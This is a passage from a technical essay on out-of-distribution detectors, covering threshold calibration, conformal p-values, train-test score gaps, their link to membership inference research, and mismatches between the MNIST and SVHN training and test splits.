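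Part of the excess probably comes from using only 50 batches to set the threshold. If a new batch behaves like those 50, it has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than all of them. Even the strictest threshold therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 2%, so a rate of 1% could not be achieved. Nalisnick and colleagues report that using more than 50 batches didn't markedly change the performance, so the small number of batches is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

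The t-test used no validation data, yet on FashionMNIST its rejection rate stayed within a percentage point of the target. This suggests that these models had little train-test gap for a validation set to correct. For a Glow model trained on house numbers, with batches of ten, the t-test rejected 4% of ordinary batches and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of likelihoods, rejected 8%, while the typicality test rejected almost none. With batches of 25, all three tests rejected between 2% and 3%. The Glow results are only weak evidence that the validation set was needed.

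Moreover, the validation images in these experiments came from the published test split. Nalisnick and colleagues used 5,000 images from it for the threshold and another 5,000 for the evaluation, and repeated this ten times with different random halves. That is a legitimate way to hold out data. But the threshold and the evaluation then share a source, so the typicality test's low rates don't show that the training and test splits match. (A low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee detection either: under a model of celebrity faces, the test couldn't tell CIFAR images from faces.)

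### Why batch size matters

Averaging M scores divides their random spread by √M but leaves a systematic gap unchanged. A gap of d standard deviations between individual samples therefore becomes d√M standard deviations between batches.

Glow's AUROC of 0.564 corresponds to a gap of 0.23 standard deviations. If someone sets the typicality threshold on batches of training images for a nominal rate of 1%, then under the normal approximation the test flags 1.2% of single test images, 7.6% of test batches of 25, and 59% of test batches of 150. A gap that hardly matters for single images can therefore make the detector useless for large batches.

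Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect in larger batches. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. But averaging over a batch makes any consistent difference from the reference data easier to detect, whether the images are a new kind of input or just ones the model never trained on. Detectors that average over batches therefore have the greatest need for a threshold set on held-out data.

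### Conformal p-values

A p-value is the probability that an in-distribution input would get a score at least as high as the one observed. Nobody knows this probability exactly, but a calibration set of n held-out in-distribution samples provides a substitute with a precise guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse it in detail. With higher scores meaning more likely out-of-distribution, the conformal p-value is

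p(x) = (1 + number of calibration samples that score at least S(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most the target α.

Suppose a detector with a target false alarm rate of 5% has 19 calibration samples and scores one new in-distribution sample. If the 20 samples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has the highest score one time in 20. Its p-value is then 1/20, and the detector flags it. Otherwise its p-value is at least 2/20, and it passes. The false alarm rate is therefore 5%, whatever the model or the distribution of its scores. With n calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1% needs at least 99 samples, and with fewer the detector never flags anything.

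Samples are "alike" here if they are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Training samples and new samples generally aren't once the model is trained, so the calibration samples must be separate from the training samples. Reehorst and Schniter set a stricter requirement that the calibration set be independent of any data used to design the detector. If the guarantee is to hold exactly, this rules out a validation set already used to choose the number of neighbours or the best saved version of the model.

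Holding out data for calibration leaves less for training, which is a problem when the dataset is small. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a compromise called cross-conformal calibration, which divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten detectors, each on all but one part. Each detector then scores the samples in the part it wasn't trained on. The guarantee is weaker than with a single separate calibration set, but every sample is used for both training and calibration.

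A conformal threshold corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't remove the train-test gap. Even a detector that fails the train-test check completely will flag about 5% of new samples if its threshold is set on a calibration set. Comparing a threshold from the training scores with one from part of the published training set that was set aside before training helps locate the problem. If the first flags 11% of the test set and the second flags 5%, the gap comes from training. If both flag 11%, the published training and test sets probably weren't drawn from the same distribution.

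### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α for an in-distribution x. This probability is an average over the new sample and all possible calibration sets. A user has just one calibration set, and the detector's false alarm rate with that set may be higher or lower than α.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 samples and the target false alarm rate is 5%. The detector flags x if (1 + count)/1,001 is at most 0.05, where count is the number of calibration samples that score at least as high as x. This requires a count of at most 49, so the threshold is the 50th highest calibration score. For each calibration score, some share of the in-distribution population scores above it. These shares are random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the actual false alarm rate is the 50th smallest of them.

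With 1,000 calibration samples and a 5% target, the realised false-positive rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, with a mean of 50/1,001, or just under 5%, and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. The rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and exceeds 5% for nearly half of them. The guarantee allows this because it applies only to the average across calibration sets. With 10,000 calibration samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.22 points. Lower targets need more data because the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration samples and α is the target rate. Bates and colleagues point out that with a target of 1% and 1,600 calibration samples, a realised rate above 1.5% is still quite possible.

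Users who need a guarantee for their own calibration set can get one by raising the threshold. Reehorst and Schniter give a procedure for finding a threshold at which the realised rate is at most α with a chosen probability. For 1,000 calibration samples, a target of 5% and a probability of 90%, the threshold rises from the 50th highest score to the 41st, and the average false alarm rate falls to 4.1%. With only 100 samples, it rises from the 5th highest score to the 2nd, and the average rate falls to about 2%. Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more OOD samples. Bates and colleagues give a version that holds for all targets at once, so the user can choose the target after seeing the scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) applies the same kind of correction to benchmark results, so that a finite test set doesn't make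 a detector's false alarm rate look lower than it is.

Chance variation in the calibration set matters most when someone combines many p-values. If the calibration scores are a little low, every new sample looks slightly too extreme, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but p-values computed from the same calibration set are not. Bates and colleagues calculate that for a batch three times as large as a large calibration set, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejects an all-ordinary batch 20.5% of the time. They also derive a correction.

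The formula guarantees nothing about OOD samples, and even a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't apply within each class. A detector with an overall false alarm rate of 5% could flag half the images in a class that makes up a tenth of the data and none of the images in other classes.

### Exchangeability in practice

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with samples that are not strictly exchangeable, such as the successive states of a robot, where each state depends on the last. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats the whole sequence as one sample. It calibrates on complete successful runs and bounds the probability of any false alarm during a new one. A 5% limit on each step would be of little use, because a run of 100 steps would have 100 chances of a false alarm.

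In Wang's data, recorded weeks apart, histograms of the collisions differed far more between runs than within a run. A detector that compared new data with a reference from earlier runs therefore failed, so Wang compared each stretch of data with the rest of its own run. The scores of clean data then had nearly the same distribution in every run, and a threshold set on earlier runs also worked on later ones. With this approach, the main detector found 43% of the artificially inserted faults at a false alarm rate of 1.0%. Because stretches from the same run resemble each other, the simple standard error given earlier would be too small, so Wang computed the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

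The calibration set may also contain unnoticed outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they often push the false alarm rate well below the target. The detector then misses real outliers. In an extreme case, 50 of 1,000 calibration samples are outliers and have the 50 highest scores. The threshold for a 5% target is then the lowest outlier score, so the detector flags only the more extreme outliers and almost no ordinary samples. A false alarm rate far below its target is therefore also a reason to inspect the data.

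### The share of flags that are wrong

Even with a correct false alarm rate, a user can't tell from that rate alone how far to trust a flag. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a robot's detector on held-out data and argues that any predicted movement scoring above the threshold is reliably out-of-distribution (OOD), because in-distribution movements rarely score that high. This follows only if OOD inputs are common enough. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches all of them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so 495 of its 595 flags are wrong.

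The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly limits the share of flags that are wrong. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of wrong flags stays at or below α, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. In a demonstration on sensor data from the space shuttle, Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration samples and set α to 20%. About 18% of the flags were wrong, and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

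This limit again applies to the average over calibration sets. With the limit set at 20% on mammography data, Bates and colleagues found that the share of wrong flags was about 29% or more for one calibration set in ten. Their stricter p-values lowered that figure to 17%, but the share of outliers detected fell from 18% to 6%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead derives upper bounds on the share of wrong flags that hold simultaneously across thresholds, so a user can compare several before choosing one.

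## When the detector recognises its own training data

Setting the threshold on held-out samples corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't remove the train-test gap. The gap exists partly because every detector described so far is fitted to its training samples, which makes them look more ordinary than new samples from the same distribution. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for the distance-based scores.

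### Nearest neighbours

Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector stores four training samples with a single feature each, at 2, 5, 6 and 10, and uses k = 1. Each training sample is its own nearest neighbour, so its distance is 0. A new sample at 7 gets a distance of 1, because the nearest stored sample is at 6. If no new sample exactly matches a stored one, every new sample scores higher than every training sample, and the AUROC is 1.

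This failure comes entirely from how the check was run, and leaving each training sample out of the store while scoring it fixes the problem. The sample at 5 then has its nearest neighbour at 6, so its distance is 1, the same as the new sample's.

A larger k makes the mistake harder to notice but doesn't remove it. Each training sample counts as its own nearest neighbour, so its score is the distance to its (k − 1)-th real neighbour, while a new sample's score is the distance to its k-th. If the data were equally dense everywhere, the AUROC would be 0.75 for k = 2, 0.59 for k = 10 and 0.54 for k = 50. Real data vary in density, which brings these values closer to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.53 with k = 50 could therefore come from self-matches, which are worth ruling out before looking for other causes.

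Leaving a sample out of the store doesn't undo its influence on the network that computes the features. Only retraining the network without the sample would do that.

### Mahalanobis distances

The simplest Mahalanobis detector has one average and one covariance matrix, estimated from n samples with d features each. The squared distances of those n samples always add up to d(n − 1), because the covariance matrix summarises the same deviations that the distances measure. Their mean is therefore

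d(n − 1) / n.

This holds for any data. For a new sample we have to assume that the features follow a normal distribution. Its squared distance then follows a scaled F distribution, which *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) derives, and the mean is

d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d − 2)).

Most of the difference comes from the n − d − 2 in the denominator. Each fitted sample increases the estimated spread in its own direction, which reduces its own distance. This doesn't happen for new samples, because they weren't used in the fit. The effect is large when d is a sizeable fraction of n.

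*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the full distribution for fitted samples, a scaled Beta distribution. With both distributions known, we can work out the approximate AUROC of the train-test check:

| Samples n | Features d | Mean, fitted samples | Mean, new samples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,004 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 512 | 512 | 571 | 0.89 |
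| 5,000 | 51 | 51 | 51.5 | 0.52 |
| 50,000 | 512 | 512 | 517 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the threshold that flags 5% of the fitted samples is about 536. New samples average 1,004 with a standard deviation of 90, so the detector flags practically all of them. This happens because the detector has too few samples for a covariance matrix of that size, not because of a fault in the data or a bug in the code.

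The second row uses a separate covariance matrix for each CIFAR-10 class, estimated from 5,000 training images. This wouldn't work with CIFAR-100, because 500 images per class are too few to produce an invertible matrix for 512 features. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) recommends sharing one matrix across the classes in such cases. It also keeps only the combinations of features that carry 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. The aim was numerical stability, but the third row shows that a cut of that size would also nearly close the gap.

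Lee and colleagues' detector already uses one covariance matrix for all classes and estimates only the means separately for each class. On CIFAR-100, with 512 features, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.56.

Real features don't follow a normal distribution closely. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the lengths of the feature vectors differ from what the fitted normal distributions predict. Extra variation between samples would make a given gap harder to see, while the network's own fit to the training images would widen the gap. The table is therefore a guide to when this problem is likely, and the actual value has to come from running the check.

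### Likelihood and confidence

No such formula exists for a deep generative model, but the direction of the effect is clear because training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model had a gap of 0.078 bits per value between training and test images. This adds up to 240 bits over the 3,072 values of an image, so a typical training image is about 2²⁴⁰ times as probable under the model as a typical test image.

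Despite the 240-bit gap, the Glow model of Serrà and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.564, because the likelihoods of different photographs vary by far more than that. An AUROC depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores.

Classifiers also become more confident about the images they trained on. In *out of distribution detection using focal loss*, Kelcey (2020) pooled the published training and test images of eight CIFAR-10 classes and split them again. The classifier got 97.0% of its training images right and 80.3% of its test images. Kelcey's OOD score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is higher when the classifier spreads probability more evenly across classes. The score was lowest on the training images and about equal on the validation and test images. Because the new splits mixed the published ones, a difference between the published splits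 can't explain this result.

Kelcey then retrained the last layer on a separate calibration set. Test accuracy rose slightly, to 81.0%, but the classifier was still most confident about its original training images, so part of the gap probably comes from the features. If so, it also affects detectors that measure distances between features.

Researchers disagree about the role of overconfidence. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that it hides the training data, because confidence doesn't distinguish the training images when a classifier is nearly certain about everything. They describe a trade-off in which classifiers that are better at giving low confidence to unfamiliar inputs reveal more of their training data. Jebreel et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under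 Realistic Assumptions*, argue instead that training samples are recognisable because the classifier is overconfident about them. Both positions can hold if what matters is the gap between confidence on training images and confidence on other images, which is small when a classifier is overconfident about everything and large when it is overconfident only about its training images. A change that makes confidence a better OOD score could then also make the train-test check harder to pass.

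### The failed check as a membership inference attack

Privacy researchers study the same gap as membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training set. They worry that this can reveal private information. If a hospital trains a model on participants in a study of one disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person probably has the disease.

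The simplest membership inference attack computes the model's loss on a sample and labels the sample a member of the training set if the loss is low. Researchers test it on training samples (members) and held-out samples (non-members). With an OOD score in place of the loss, this test is the train-test check. Both have the same AUROC, which is the chance that a random held-out sample scores higher than a random training sample. A detector that fails the check because it has fit its training samples therefore also works as a membership inference attack.

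*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 ImageNet training images as members and 10,000 validation images as non-members, the same split someone would use to check an ImageNet detector. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) tested attacks on non-members from other distributions and found that a simple attack based on the loss had a strong AUROC, because the model was less confident about those samples. The loss therefore served as both a membership score and an out-of-distribution score.

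Membership inference and out-of-distribution detection concern opposite ends of the score distribution. Membership researchers usually report the share of training samples they can identify while wrongly naming 1% of held-out samples as members, which depends on the lowest scores. False alarms come from the highest scores. A detector may therefore be nearly useless for identifying individual training samples and still flag too many ordinary inputs.

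Fitting also affects some training samples more than others. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) added 1,000 images from other sources to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Images from a slightly different collection were easier to recognise as members than typical CIFAR-10 images. If OOD scores behave the same way, training most lowers the scores of unusual samples, which would otherwise fill the upper tail. A threshold set on training scores would then be lower than expected from the AUROC, and new unusual samples would exceed it more often.

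### Why subtracting the compressed length can widen the gap

Serrà and colleagues subtracted the compressed length of an image from its negative log-likelihood, and with Glow the AUROC for CIFAR-10's own test set rose from 0.564 to 0.618. To see how this can happen, suppose four training images have negative log-likelihoods of 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 bits per value, and four test images of matching complexity have 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 5.1. The test image scores higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625. If the images in each set compress to 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 bits per value, then after the subtraction every training image scores −0.5 and every test image scores −0.4, and the AUROC rises to 1.

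The gap between training and test images is 0.1 bits both before and after subtracting the compression program's output. The program has never been fitted to any of these images, so it treats training and test images alike. Subtracting its output therefore removes the variation between simple and complex images but leaves the effect of training.

Glow's published AUROCs are consistent with this explanation. If the scores follow bell curves, the distance between the training and test histograms grew from 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations. If the gap in bits stayed the same, the spread of the scores must have shrunk to a little over half its previous size. That is plausible because compressed length and likelihood were closely related in those experiments. If they had been unrelated, subtracting one from the other would have increased the spread and reduced the distance in standard deviations.

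Membership researchers use a similar correction on purpose. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for passages that the language model GPT-2 had memorised. They generated 200,000 texts with each of three methods and ranked them by how well GPT-2 predicted them. Many of the top texts were repetitive, such as the same sentence over and over. The researchers therefore added a second ranking based on log-perplexity, which measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts each token (a word or part of one) on average. They divided each text's log-perplexity by its length after compression with the program zlib. A repetitive text compresses to a very short length, so it no longer gets an exceptionally low value.

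For each ranking they inspected 100 of the top 1,000 texts. These are the numbers that turned out to be memorised:

| Ranking | First generation method | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Log perplexity divided by zlib length | 59 | 46 | 67 |

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) gives the same explanation for the correction, that training optimised the model for its members and nobody tailored zlib to them. Carlini and colleagues divided where Serrà and colleagues subtracted to get S. They also searched texts that GPT-2 had generated, so their counts describe the top of a ranking and can't be converted into an AUROC between training and test sets. But both scores are low when a model predicts something much better than a general-purpose compressor does. Carlini and colleagues took a low score as a sign of memorisation, while Serrà and colleagues took it as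 a sign that an image was in-distribution.

### What recent membership results imply for detectors

How much a model reveals varies a great deal between kinds of model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the most controlled test on language models. They repeated the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by a coin flip. The developers' own run, which lacked the inserted documents, showed what the model would have been like without them. For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one of each pair inserted once, the AUROCs were:

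| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.519 |
| Loss relative to zlib length | 0.517 |
| Loss relative to the loss the model itself expects at each token | 0.566 |
| Loss minus that of the model before the last stage | 0.603 |
| Loss minus that of a model trained on the developers' data in another order | 0.745 |
| Loss minus that of the developers' own run | 0.767 |

The first row most resembles a plain likelihood detector, and it would pass the train-test check for most purposes. The last row shows that inserted documents are much easier to detect after subtracting the reference. Inserting a document raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.519 means that the losses of different documents had a spread of about 0.33 nats, and 0.767 means that subtracting the reference reduced the spread to about 0.02.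 This is the same operation as subtracting the compressed length, but the reference is a much better baseline.

The zlib correction didn't help here, probably because these ordinary papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts contained little of the repetitive text it is good at removing.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared text that a model had processed before a certain training step with text that came later in the same shuffled sequence. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the loss had AUROCs of 0.506 to 0.513 and the zlib score about 0.50. None of the attacks they tried did significantly better than chance. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the results don't rule out an AUROC like 0.519.

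A model can learn a lot and still produce a low AUROC in these experiments. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on inserted scientific papers also made papers that were not inserted more likely, by 0.042 nats per token. Inserting a particular paper made it more likely by only another 0.023 nats per token. A detector needs the first effect because it should treat new papers of a familiar kind as in-distribution, but only the second effect contributes to the train-test gap.

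The second effect was almost exactly proportional to the number of times a paper appeared, up to 32 times. At a 1% error rate, the best-informed attack could identify 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. Image models usually go through their training set many times, which is a reason to expect larger gaps in image detectors.

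Kowalczuk and colleagues found very large gaps in some image models that generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Attacks borrowed from language models mostly failed, and the best identified 16.7% of the training images at a 1% error rate, on the largest model. A new attack identified 94.6%. It used the difference between the model's output with and without the image's class label, which is another way of subtracting a baseline. Comparable attacks on diffusion models identified only 6.4%.

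For diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in many steps, the gap also depends on the noise level. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) finds the clearest difference between training images and held-out images at moderately low noise, roughly steps 10 to 300 out of 1,000. The difference fades with heavy noise. When building an OOD score from a diffusion model, it therefore helps to run the train-test check separately for each noise level.

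### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to estimate the detector's averages and covariances from samples that the network didn't train on. Montazeran and Köthe did this with a score based on gradients, the changes that an input would cause in the model's weights. Using held-out samples leaves less data for the estimates. With 5,000 held-out images instead of 50,000 training images, a covariance matrix of 512 features is much noisier, and by the formula above the mean distance of new samples rises from 517 to 571. But the distance rises for training and test samples alike. The remedy doesn't remove the part of the gap that comes from the network's weights.

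Leave-one-out scoring avoids setting data aside. Each training sample gets the score it would have had if the detector had never used it. For nearest neighbours this only means skipping the self-match. For the Mahalanobis detector with one average it takes one line of algebra, because for large n a squared distance of D becomes approximately

D / (1 − D/n).

With n = 1,000, this turns a distance of 500 into 1,000, and with n = 50,000, it turns 512 into 517. Both results are close to the means for new samples. The detector treats new inputs as before, but the training scores can now be used in place of scores from new samples, for instance when setting a threshold.

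Applying leave-one-out scoring to the network itself would require 50,000 training runs on CIFAR-10. Cross-conformal calibration needs only a handful, and Hennhöfer and colleagues point out in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) that it also depends less on how a single split of the data turns out. But some of their versions require extra computation after training because they keep all the models and run every new input through each one.

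Stopping training earlier reduces the gap. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA, an attack that compares a model's loss on a sample with the losses of many reference models, some trained on the sample and some not. Against a language model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUROC was 0.573 after one pass through the training data and 0.797 after ten. They also trained a smaller model in two ways that used the same computation. The AUROC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. An OOD score without reference models would presumably show smaller differences, but more data and fewer passes should still help.

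It is less clear whether early stopping harms detection. Montazeran and Köthe compared partly trained Glow models with models trained for the full 250 epochs, or passes through the data. When they used likelihood to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from traffic signs, the AUROC was 0.631 after 50 epochs and 0.55 after full training. With their gradient score and a model trained on house numbers, the AUROC for detecting celebrity faces was 0.985 after 10 epochs and 0.938 after full training.

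Early stopping sometimes hurt detection. With the gradient score and a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for small ImageNet images was 0.589 after 100 epochs and 0.700 after full training. The listed stopping points range from the first epoch to the 150th, and a user without OOD samples couldn't use AUROC to choose among them. All the "out" sets came from other datasets, so the study shows that early stopping often doesn't worsen detection and sometimes improves it, but not that the train-test gap shrank.

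Early stopping, randomly altering the training images and penalising large weights are all ordinary precautions against overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez found that combining such precautions made LiRA much less effective on image classifiers without reducing their accuracy. Starting from a network already trained on a larger dataset weakened the attack further and improved accuracy. They also found that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks the attack's success. A developer can monitor this ratio during training with almost no extra computation, and run the full check when it rises.

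Training with differential privacy limits how much any one sample can change the weights and adds random noise to the updates, which mathematically guarantees that membership is hard to infer. But it also slows training and makes the model less accurate, so it is hard to justify as a fix for an OOD detector unless privacy is also a goal.

### Does the gap matter if training samples never return?

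A detector's scores on its training samples may not matter in deployment, where it receives new inputs. If the developer sets the threshold on held-out samples, the false alarm rate is right on average, and the usual benchmark measures how well the detector separates new ordinary inputs from OOD ones. A developer who has set the threshold this way and run the benchmark can reasonably accept an AUROC of 0.55 on the train-test check.

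A large gap, however, can be a sign that the detector also works badly on new inputs. In the example with 1,000 samples and 500 features, the distances of new samples had a standard deviation of 90, compared with 32 if the covariance matrix were known exactly. Estimating the matrix also increases the distances of OOD samples, but only about twofold. As a result, it multiplies the number of standard deviations by which an OOD sample stands out by about √(1 − d/n), which in this example reduces 3 standard deviations to 2.1. Correcting the threshold doesn't reverse this loss. With 50,000 samples and 512 features, the loss is negligible.

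The premise can also be false, because training samples, or samples very like them, do sometimes recur. Suppose that half the visitors to the skin clinic are returning patients whose earlier photographs are in the training set. If the detector flags 2% of their new photographs and 8% of first-time patients' photographs, the overall false alarm rate is the intended 5%, but four fifths of the false alarms come from first-time patients.

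If the clinic shows the OOD score to users, the gap between training and held-out scores becomes a privacy problem, even when no training sample returns in normal use. Anyone with a copy of a patient's photograph can submit it, and an unusually low score would suggest that the photograph was in the training data.

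## When the training and test sets are not drawn alike

The train-test check assumes that the published training and test sets come from the same distribution. Suppose the skin clinic's training photographs came from one hospital and its test photographs from another with a different camera. A detector that gave the test photographs higher scores would fail the check, but its scores would be right because the photographs really would be different. Early stopping or leave-one-out scoring wouldn't change that. A failed check is therefore a reason to find out how the publishers divided the data.

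### Who wrote the MNIST digits

MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, has a carefully made split that still isn't random. The digits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which collected digits from Census Bureau employees for training and from high-school students for testing. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, points out that the two groups' forms went through different procedures for cutting out single digits. The students' digits were also much harder to recognise, and LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they mixed the groups for this reason. Their training set has 30,000 digits from each group, their published test set has 5,000 from each, and nobody wrote digits for both sets.

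In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the images back to the NIST collection. The students' half of the test set looks like a random selection from 250 writers. The employees' half is a run of 4,999 consecutive images written by only 48 people. So at most 298 people wrote the published test set, while Wagstaff counts 539 writers for the training set. LeCun and colleagues say the employees' digits come first in the test file, but Yadav and Bottou found them in the second half, which matters to anyone scoring the two groups separately.

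The two sets have the same proportions of employees and students, but their digits aren't independent draws. Someone who slants one six probably slants most of them, and each of the 48 employees contributed about 104 digits. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of samples by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of samples per person and ρ is the correlation between two samples from the same person. If the OOD scores of one person's digits had a correlation of only 0.05, the 4,999 digits would pin down the average score no better than about 810 independent ones. The standard errors in the earlier sections count every image as an independent draw, so they are too small for MNIST.

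### Two-sample tests on the published splits

A two-sample test calculates how often two sets drawn from the same distribution would differ at least as much as the observed sets do. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran such tests on the original splits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. They first reduced each image to a few numbers because images have hundreds or thousands of pixel values. Across their experiments with artificial shifts, the most useful numbers were the ten class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. They compared the two sets on each of the ten with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and reported a shift if any p-value was below 0.05/10. Dividing by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

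They also tried a domain classifier, a network trained to tell which of two sets an image came from. They trained it on half of each set and compared its accuracy on the other halves with the 50% expected from guessing. If those halves contain 10,000 images in total, the standard error is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence of a difference.

It is essential to measure the domain classifier's accuracy on images it hasn't trained on. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, showed this by drawing three random groups of images from one collection and training a network to tell them apart. With 10,000 images per group, the network could reach 100% accuracy on its training images by memorising each one's group. On new images from the same groups, it was right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026)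 includes a similar control for another two-sample test, comparing separate random draws of the same handwritten digit. Because the samples in these controls come from the same distribution, a test that often finds a difference between them is faulty.

Rabanser and colleagues got the class probabilities from a classifier trained on the training images, but they ran the tests on validation and test images. The classifier hadn't trained on either set, so the kind of train-test gap described in the previous section couldn't cause an alarm.

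Testing still detected a difference between MNIST's training and test sets. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most typical of one set were sixes. On average, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A separate pixel-by-pixel comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels). Rabanser and colleagues chose the sixes after looking at the data, which makes a small p-value easier to find, but dividing the threshold by another ten to account for the choice of digit wouldn't change the conclusion.

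"Failing Loudly" judged the shift harmless by measuring how often the digit classifier correctly labelled the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set. This is a sensible way to decide whether the digit classifier still works, but it doesn't settle whether an OOD detector would flag the open sixes. If the digit classifier labels them correctly, a user would regard those flags as a nuisance.

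A control with COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from many angles, gave the expected results. When Rabanser and colleagues shuffled all the angles together before splitting, the tests detected no shift. When they put the views from 0° to 175° in one set and those from 180° to 355° in the other, the tests detected a shift, even though the object classifier worked equally well on both sets.

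### What the tests can miss

Rabanser and colleagues discuss a shift only in the MNIST split, but a test that detects no shift is weak evidence that two sets match. With 10,000 test images, their best method detected 79% of the artificial shifts and the domain classifier detected 67%. With 100 images, these figures fell to 47% and 21%. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected slight random noise in only 10% of cases.

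*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports a mismatch between the training and test sets of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The method is to draw two separate random subsets of the training set and compare the distance between them with the distance from one of them to a test subset of the same size. If the published split were random, the two distances should be about equal.

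This mismatch may be why Havtorn and colleagues' two likelihood bounds for SVHN had train-test AUROCs on opposite sides of 0.5. Memorisation couldn't easily explain that result. One bound includes fine detail that the other largely leaves out, so the test images could be more typical than the training images in one respect and less typical in the other.

For MNIST, the evidence of a difference has grown stronger. Reis and Izbicki (2023), in *Spectral smooth tests for goodness-of-fit*, compared the whole training and test sets and got a p-value below 0.001. They then tested each digit separately:

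| Digit | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.267 |

With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, the threshold would be 0.005, and seven of the ten digits would still differ. The method also estimates how much more common each kind of image is in one set than in the other. Sevens with a bar through the stem were more typical of the training set.

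Neither group of researchers tested whether a few writers' habits could explain their results. Crossing sevens is a habit, so one writer supplies many crossed sevens or none. Both groups' tests treat the images as independent draws, but only 48 employees wrote half of the test set. A few people's habits could therefore produce very small p-values even if NIST had picked the writers at random from one population. The tests do show that the MNIST split isn't a random division of the images, but not that the people behind the test set write differently from people in general.

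A tiny p-value also doesn't mean that a detector will fail the check. Havtorn and colleagues' three scores for MNIST had train-test AUROCs within 0.015 of 0.5. The sets differ in slant and in crossed sevens, but the difference barely affects those scores. A detector more sensitive to slant might have an AUROC further from 0.5.

### Differences in file processing

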